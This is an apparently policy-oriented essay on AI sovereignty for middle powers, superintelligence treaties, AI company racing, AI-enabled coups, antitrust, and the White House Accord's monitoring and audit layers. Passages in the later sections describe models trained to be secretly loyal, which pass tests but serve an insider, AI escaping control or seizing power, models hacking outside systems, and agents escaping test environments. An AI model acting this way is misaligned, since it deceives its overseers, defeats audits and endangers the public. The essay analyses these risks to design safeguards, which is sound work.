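They also expect money to decide the contest, since empires have often collapsed under the cost of defending what they held. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence. The economist Andrew Watt replies that such debts are not a crushing burden for a government that borrows in the currency it issues. Watt also notes that the essay barely mentions Europe, and asks whether Europe could concentrate on using AI while keeping control of some bottlenecks.

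### Building at home

According to Nolan’s *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026), foreign suppliers provide over four-fifths of the European Union's technology and 70% of its cloud services. In early June, shortly before the Mythos shutdown, the European Commission proposed a package aiming for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, AI and software, but it has not confirmed who will pay. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

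The most concrete part of Europe's effort is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. Several other countries have programmes of their own:

| Place | Programme | Resources | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money | Tender opened in July; first sites expected around mid-2028 |
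| Japan | Noetra, which develops AI for robots and industry | 44 investors and a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips | First major model due around 2028, robotics model around 2030 |
| South Korea | Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Public support for competing groups of companies | Epoch AI listed four Korean models from the first half of 2026 as notable |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years, from 2024 | Cheap access to chips for start-ups and researchers |
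| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE data centre | $30 billion | Iran threatened to destroy it in April |

The European plan's full €30 billion is about what five American technology companies together expect to invest every 18 days in 2026, much of it in AI. South Korea has achieved more with less money, but Brookings does not consider its models equal to the best American and Chinese ones. Japan's cluster will still run on American chips.

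The Gulf states have more money and energy than most states, but they depend on American chips and companies. In return, the United States may want them to move away from Chinese technology. Carchidi and Soliman describe Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, as part of an American effort to get the United Arab Emirates to do so.

A government that moves its computing to data centres at home to escape American control may make it easier for a neighbour to destroy. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, report that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Emirates on 1 March, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain.

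Local data centres can still help states bargain. AI Frontiers reports that in May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent compute from its competitor xAI. A company that short of capacity has good reason to lobby against a measure that would deprive it of European data centres and customers. But it cannot overrule its government, as the June order showed.

### Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

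A hospital running a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers could ignore the June order. Brookings recommends keeping such models as a fallback and notes that cheap Chinese ones weaken the case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. Europe could also develop smaller models that need less electricity, as Sandra Wachter of Oxford University suggested to Nolan.

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. China's GLM-5.4, for example, had a high cost per task. Running a model independently also requires compute, and the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI compute. A downloaded model will keep working if its developer stops publishing new versions, but it will gradually fall behind.

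The more serious objection to open-weight models is that criminals can download them too. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but nobody can do that to a copy on a criminal's own computer, and the criminal can train away its safeguards. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with a Chinese open-weight model show that this danger is no longer hypothetical. The risk is hard to separate from the benefit to other states, because both exist only if no government can switch off or recall a downloaded model.

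However, a fallback doesn't need every ability of a frontier model. A hospital needs one that can summarise records and plan staff rotas, and it loses little if that model is poor at hacking. Developers could test for dangerous abilities before publishing, and give defenders access first to any model that can hack, so they have time to fix flaws. This would preserve most of an open model's value as a counterweight, but only if developers in every leading country did it.

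### Buying from both sides

Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that, after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". But a second supplier protects a country only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. If each had a 10% chance of cutting the country off in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1%. If one government controlled both suppliers, that chance could be close to 10%. A second American supplier may not help much, since OpenAI also limited its latest model to vetted partners in June at Washington's request.

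Kazakhstan has gone further by joining both sides' initiatives. It signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, and became a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation. This costs little money, but Kazakhstan may soon lose American goodwill over it. A draft State Department letter would forbid overlapping memberships, a plan China condemned in August, though the department may never send the letter. Brookings notes that the letter's phrase "duplicative initiatives" is broad enough to cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea that has nothing to do with China.

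Even governments that dislike their dependence have moved closer to Washington. India joined Pax Silica in February, at a summit in New Delhi where delegates discussed a coalition of middle powers. The European Union joined in late June, within weeks of the cut-off, though France at first opposed it. Membership can protect them against Chinese pressure over minerals, but it does not stop the United States from switching off a model.

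### Pooling resources

In January Carney urged middle powers to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", the giant cloud companies (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026). The following month Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In April the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a partnership, which Fortune (2026) presented as part of a search for alternatives to American and Chinese AI. These are mainly agreements to cooperate and have not yet produced a rival to the leading models.

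Brookings proposes a larger plan, which it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what requires scale, such as big training runs, data centres and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would focus on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where customers care about who controls the equipment as well as what it costs. Competing with China on price would be hopeless, given that it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

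The plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and existing European and national programmes can plausibly supply only tens of billions. Brookings proposes using government purchasing to make up some of the difference. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that to shared AI projects would create €20 billion of annual demand. Companies could borrow against these contracts, as Airbus did with its first aircraft orders.

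Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers committed to buying them. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure, had working groups and standards, but no single party had to deliver a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A coalition in which every member wants a data centre and a national champion would probably fail in the same way. Brookings proposes that countries get access in proportion to their contributions and that no single member can veto major decisions.

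### Using a bottleneck

The United States also depends on its allies. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan supply memory chips and chipmaking materials. A government that could stop these supplies might hope to deter the United States from cutting off its access to AI in the future.

So far, Washington has had much of the control over how its allies use these bottlenecks. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Washington had pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an advanced ASML machine to China, and the export licence was not renewed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the American controls of October 2022 dragged Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the contest. American rules also cover some foreign equipment that contains American technology. The allies'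 companies lost Chinese sales as a result, and their governments did not gain guaranteed access to American models. The European Union first got access to Mythos about two months after selected American organisations did.

Timing also favours the United States. It can switch off a model in an afternoon, whereas American chip supplies would decline only gradually if ASML stopped delivering new machines. Taiwan could do damage faster, but the risk would be enormous because it relies on American support against China. Brookings advises against open threats and prefers to make each side's dependence more visible, which seems sensible for small allies. China's rare-earth restrictions helped bring about a truce, but China has a much larger economy that could withstand retaliation, and it does not depend on American protection.

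### A model of AI sovereignty

In June 2026 Clancy and Naugle published a system-dynamics model, which represents a problem as quantities that influence one another through feedback loops. It begins with a cabinet of AI chips and the electricity and water needed to run it. Cabinets fill data centres, and data centres add up to a country's total compute. The country also needs skilled workers and data to train frontier models. One measure of sovereignty is:

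compute sovereignty = compute under the country's own control ÷ all the compute it uses

As AI use grows, resources such as electricity become scarce. The government invests in more capacity, which arrives after a delay and allows use to grow again. If the investment comes too late, the shortage reduces demand and growth stalls. A country can therefore buy plenty of chips and still be unable to use them. Relying on foreign compute and workers can postpone the shortage, but it makes the country more dependent on other countries.

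The second loop is rivalry. When an adversary gains AI power, a government feels threatened and adds capacity, which gives the adversary a reason to do the same. Either side may also try to reduce the other's capacity through sabotage, economic pressure or attacks on data centres. A state that builds AI capacity to avoid depending on an ally could therefore start an arms race with an adversary.

The model does not quantify the strength of these loops or the length of the delays, so it cannot show whether seven gigafactories are enough, or whether a power shortage will hold Europe back more than a chip shortage. Clancy and Naugle also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power that states compete over, so the model is not evidence that it will. They leave out efficiency improvements, which matter a great deal if better algorithms now produce most of the progress.

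A high sovereignty score can also be misleading. A country that uses ten units of compute and controls two of them scores 20%. If foreigners cut off the other eight, its score rises to 100% while its compute falls by four-fifths. Clancy and Naugle measure national power separately for this reason, and a government should want its sovereignty score and its power to rise together.

### How much independence is worth buying?

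Independence can waste money. If ten countries each spend €2 billion on a separate model, none of them can train one as large as they could by pooling the €20 billion. Independence can also leave people with worse tools. A company that has to use a weak domestic model loses productivity every day, whereas a foreign supplier may never cut off access. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that countries such as Britain and Canada would do better to concentrate on using AI well.

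Suppose a cut-off has a 5% chance of happening in any year and would cost a country 1% of its annual output. Complete protection would then be worth 0.05% of output a year, or roughly €9 billion for the European Union. A tested open-weight fallback might prevent much of the loss for far less. The €9 billion estimate leaves out concessions a government might make on trade or defence because it feared a cut-off, and these could cost more than the cut-off itself. The estimate would also rise as AI became more important. This supports steady spending on fallbacks, defences and the ability to switch suppliers, but not an attempt to match American companies.

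Sovereignty over AI also creates a political risk. A government that controls its country's main models, data centres and records can use them to watch citizens or deny critics access. A foreign company can sometimes refuse a demand that a state-backed domestic company would have to obey. People are safer if courts can review the government's use of AI and citizens can choose another supplier, because otherwise ending foreign control may simply give the local government the same power.

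### Could middle powers stop a race to superintelligence?

None of these strategies would protect a country from a superpower with a decisive strategic advantage. Middle powers might therefore do better to stop anyone from building superintelligence. One proposed agreement would bar members from selling AI hardware and software to countries that refused to join, and limit purchases of those countries' AI services. Penalties would rise to complete economic isolation as a country pursued more dangerous research. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

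The proposal suits countries that cannot win the race. Their main alternative is to side with a superpower and hope that it keeps control of its AI and respects their independence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team argues that a similar agreement could work without every country joining if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. But in the institute's own plan, the United States and China lead the coalition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will does not yet exist even for that.

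Middle powers acting alone would have leverage over new chips. If the compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, the total stock will grow at about the same rate, so a complete embargo would leave a superpower after one year with only about 40% of the compute it had expected. But it would keep the chips it already had, which could be enough to finish a dangerous project, especially if progress came mostly from better algorithms. The embargo might also persuade its government to hurry.

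The coalition would also be hard to assemble. The proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. The European Union, Japan and South Korea together meet the first condition but have only about 8% of the world's population. They would need India or several other large countries to join, as well as Taiwan for its chip factories. The United States could offer each country military protection or access to models in return for staying out. It could also switch off their AI services long before an embargo did the United States much harm.

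The self-defence clause is the weakest part. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat would rarely be believable, and a government that did believe it might strike first. Trade restrictions are less dangerous, but middle powers currently lack the unity and independence to impose them on both superpowers.

They could use the same leverage to make the smaller demand that the United States and China admit neutral inspectors to their laboratories. The two countries are reluctant to admit each other's inspectors, and Britain already has some of the world's strongest expertise in testing AI models. A coalition could provide the inspectors and make continued sales of chipmaking equipment and memory depend on both countries accepting them.

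## What does preventing hegemony require of AI companies?

Keeping any one country from dominating the others would not stop a single company, or the few people who run it, from becoming dominant. The founders of the leading AI companies have worried about this for more than a decade, and they have usually responded by starting another AI company.

### Stopping Google, then one another

The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If someone was going to do it anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015.

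OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent hegemony, but to do that they needed near parity with Google. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, because a smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook was spending, according to Fortune (2024). The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, and by 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company.

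During those talks, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", as Futurism reported. Musk feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would become the dictator. Sutskever shared that fear, and therefore thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, promises that the company will avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises that if another careful project with good values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. This second promise directly contradicts racing to build AGI first, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it still competes with all of its rivals.

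Amodei describes the strategy of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be both careful and profitable, so that others have to compete on safety too. This only works if the careful company stays near the front, since nobody needs to copy a developer that is losing. Anthropic was more aggressive with investors. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". All three objectives therefore appear among companies, sometimes within the same company.

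### Have new companies made the race safer?

The best evidence for a race to the top is that companies have copied each other's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason.

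New companies have also kept any one developer from monopolizing the field. But they have added to the competition, and quarrels among OpenAI's founders have not eased it. Musk started a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year, accusing it of betraying its non-profit aims, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes. Sutskever left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

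In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83% if the teams know one another's capabilities and are completely hostile. If the newcomers halved everyone's hostility, the risk would fall back to 67%. A founder who enters the race to make it safer would therefore need to change the other companies' behaviour a great deal just to offset the risk added by joining.

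Recent events suggest that this has not happened. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the report came out during an OpenAI event launching more autonomous products. In a share prospectus leaked the same week, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose existential risks.

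The new companies have probably made a monopoly less likely and the race faster, though nobody can know how fast Google would have moved without competitors.

### Giving the technology away

OpenAI originally planned to prevent a monopoly by sharing its research, on the theory that nobody can dominate with a technology that everyone has. In January 2016, within weeks of the launch, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI. If so, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and proposed becoming less open as the technology got more powerful, and Musk agreed.

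Access to hardware limits how far open-weight models can spread power. If a company publishes a model, someone with 100,000 chips and someone with ten can both use it, but the first can run 10,000 times as many copies.

### How a national victory could become rule by a few

Amadori and colleagues doubt that a country with a decisive advantage could be sure of staying stable internally, whereas officials who talk of the United States winning usually assume that Americans would win together. Segal warns that a company with superintelligence could itself launch cyberattacks, gain political influence or develop exotic weapons to seize power.

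In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain how this could happen, even in an established democracy. They think heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt it. They start from the premise that even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to turn up. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do.

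Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to cooperate, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance rises to 82%. Ordinary coups succeed more often than 0.004% of the time because real people watch what others do and may join whichever side seems to be winning. But the example still illustrates why it matters when AI takes over jobs in which a person could have refused.

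Another danger is that a company's chief executive, or a hacker, could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally in tests but serve that person when it mattered. If it then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. An army might install such a system without knowing whom it served.

The third danger is exclusive access. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a few executives could have abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else had, or even knew about. Taking over a government that already has an army and a tax system is much easier than conquering the world, so these executives could do it with a smaller lead.

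Each danger calls for somewhat different safeguards:

| Danger | How someone could use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who could refuse | A president puts obedient systems in place of officers and officials | Train models to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power; make military AI obey the law and not one person |
| Secret loyalties | An insider tampers with a model that the government later buys | Independent checks of training data and methods; strong security; several suppliers |
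| Exclusive access | Executives or officials use powerful models in secret | Share access among several institutions; record important uses; require more than one person's approval |

Buying from several suppliers works only if the systems can check one another. If each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of selling a disloyal system, the chance that at least one system is disloyal is 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. The chance that all three are disloyal is only one in 8,000. An army is therefore safer with three systems if every important action requires agreement from at least two, but less safe if each system controls its own weapons.

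The coup scenario requires AI that outperforms top experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and that obeys the plotters. Plotters who cannot control the AI may hand power to it after removing the people who could have stopped it. As a safeguard, a model can refuse illegal orders, but it must then judge which orders are illegal. That would be hard to do in a disputed election, because both sides would claim to be the legitimate government.

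### One project or several?

Some people want the United States or a group of allies to merge their leading AI projects into one. This would end the race between American companies but also put the most powerful systems under one group's control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects and tentatively opposes a merger.

| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
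|---|---|---|
| Security | The government has fewer sites to protect and can spend more on each | Spies and saboteurs have no single prize to concentrate on |
| Racing | Western companies stop racing one another | A merger might alarm China into racing harder |
| Oversight | Inspectors have one place to watch | Staff can move to a rival, and competitors and customers notice failures |
| Concentration of power | The government can restrain company executives | No executive or president controls all the best systems |

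Security looks like the strongest argument for merging AI companies into one project. If five companies each had a 10% chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project would be safer unless concentrated attacks made theft about four times as likely as it is at each company now. That could happen if foreign governments saw the merger as a bid for supremacy.

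It is less clear whether a government project would speed up AI development. Combining the companies' chips would allow larger training runs and more experiments, but the project might be bureaucratic and lack competitive pressure. Some critics expect it to slow development drastically. A slowdown might appeal to people who want time for safety work, but not to those who want a longer American lead.

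A more serious reply to Forethought is that each extra project is another chance to build an AI that escapes control. If five projects each had a 5% chance of doing so, the total risk would be about 23%. This calculation overstates the benefit of merging the projects if the companies use similar methods and would make the same mistakes. But if one failure is enough for a catastrophe, even a few percentage points of added risk could outweigh any political advantage of competition.

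One compromise would be to let a single supervised project train the largest general models and forbid it to do anything else. Several companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. Nobody would race to train the biggest model, and customers would still have a choice. However, anyone who planted a secret loyalty in the original model might reach every company's customers at once. Another option is an international project. Will MacAskill discusses the pros and cons in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). With several governments in control, no one president could easily take over the project, though each government would have to trust the others with its security.

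The more likely a coup seems compared with an accident, the stronger the case for having more AI projects rather than fewer. A merger would also be much harder to undo than competition, since the people in charge of the single project would have the power to prevent its breakup. That favours keeping several companies for now and finding other ways to stop them from racing.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

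American antitrust law, which protects competition, complicates this. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

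The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. This is weak evidence of a deal, since executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily promised one another anything. But if the companies did make a deal, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could forbid competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous work. The court held that anyone who thinks competition is bad for safety should ask Congress for an exemption.

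Amodei had expected this problem, and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

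Many lawyers think existing law leaves more room for cooperation than Amodei suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* says companies can already cooperate in several ways, with varying degrees of legal protection. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan.

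How much companies need an antitrust waiver depends on what they want to agree on. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a test environment, Google can fix the same flaw and both can go on competing. Sharing information like this is probably legal already. If they agree not to train a larger model until July, their customers get a worse product than competition would have given them, whatever the reason. An agreement to delay training would do much more to reduce racing, but it also carries a greater risk of becoming a cartel.

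#### How a slowdown could protect the leaders

A joint slowdown could make hegemony more likely even if everyone involved was sincere. As with countries, the leader's rivals would take longer to catch up under an equal speed limit. Safety rules can have a similar effect because small companies can least afford them. The $25 million that Alexander allows for safety tests would be trivial for Google, but it is almost a quarter of what the Chinese developer Z.ai earned in 2025.

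A ceiling on capability would let trailing companies catch up, but several companies might then be equally capable and ready to race as soon as the ceiling rose, so whoever raised it would have to do so gradually.

Governments could also apply the costliest rules only to the most powerful models, so that start-ups would not have to pay for unnecessary tests. They could require companies to publish any agreements they make and let newcomers join on equal terms, and require each limit to expire unless a regulator renews it. Companies could still share safety findings, but an agency would decide how long a slowdown lasts. Companies could not discuss prices, customers or release plans.

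### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has chosen to let companies supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They accepted four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and independent board members oversee everyone involved.

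Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei described it as only "a start". Three of the companies being sued over the alleged slowdown deal signed it, along with Musk's. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but because the accord is voluntary, it cannot exempt those meetings from antitrust law.

The accord had no deadlines until a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies then accepted:

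| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before an auditor had found anything. The company also hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

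The accord addresses accidents better than coups. The companies are to watch for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could check all of this without checking whether a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive. To guard against secret loyalties, auditors would need to examine how the company trained its models and who inside the company could use them.

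Public oversight is weaker still. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system under which federal officials review frontier models. In September a group of advocates asked him to publish the system's rules. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Officials need early access to test a model for dangers. But if only the president's staff have that access, and neither Congress nor the public knows how they use it, the review creates some of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

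### Who should set the pace?

Karpf does not want the AI industry to regulate itself, though he believes Amodei is sincere. He says the proposed rules all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He also says the company can revise its promises whenever they become inconvenient. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company.

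Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who have legal authority and the backing of regulators who can impose large fines. An evaluator at Anthropic has neither. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Someone earning $80,000 a year beside equally skilled Anthropic staff earning $400,000 will be tempted to apply for a job at the company. If Anthropic pays evaluators as much as its own staff, they depend on Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

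A regulator could solve part of this by charging AI companies a fee, using the money to pay evaluators well, and barring evaluators from joining those companies for a few years. The evaluators would also need the right to publish serious findings without the company's permission.

The case for letting companies set the pace is that they understand their models best. Segal warns that governments may miss serious weaknesses or be unprepared for sudden breakthroughs. An official who has never seen a company's strongest internal model cannot judge how long its safety work should take. A badly chosen limit could stop harmless research and fail to prevent a dangerous shortcut.

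AI companies know more about their models than the government does, which is a good reason to make them share what they know, but not to let them make the final decision. Banks also know more about their loans than the government does, and this is one reason supervisors have the right to inspect banks. Amodei has since moved some way towards Karpf's position by proposing that the government should be able to block a model. A company would still supply most of the evidence, so inspectors would need enough expertise and computing power to repeat its most important tests.

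The government could abuse such a power. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even though American forces were using its model in operations against Iran. Segal thinks the apparent aim was to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies. An administration that could block any model might threaten to do so unless a developer dropped its safeguards against a coup. Any law that creates the power should therefore require officials to give Congress their reasons, and should allow companies a quick appeal to an independent court.
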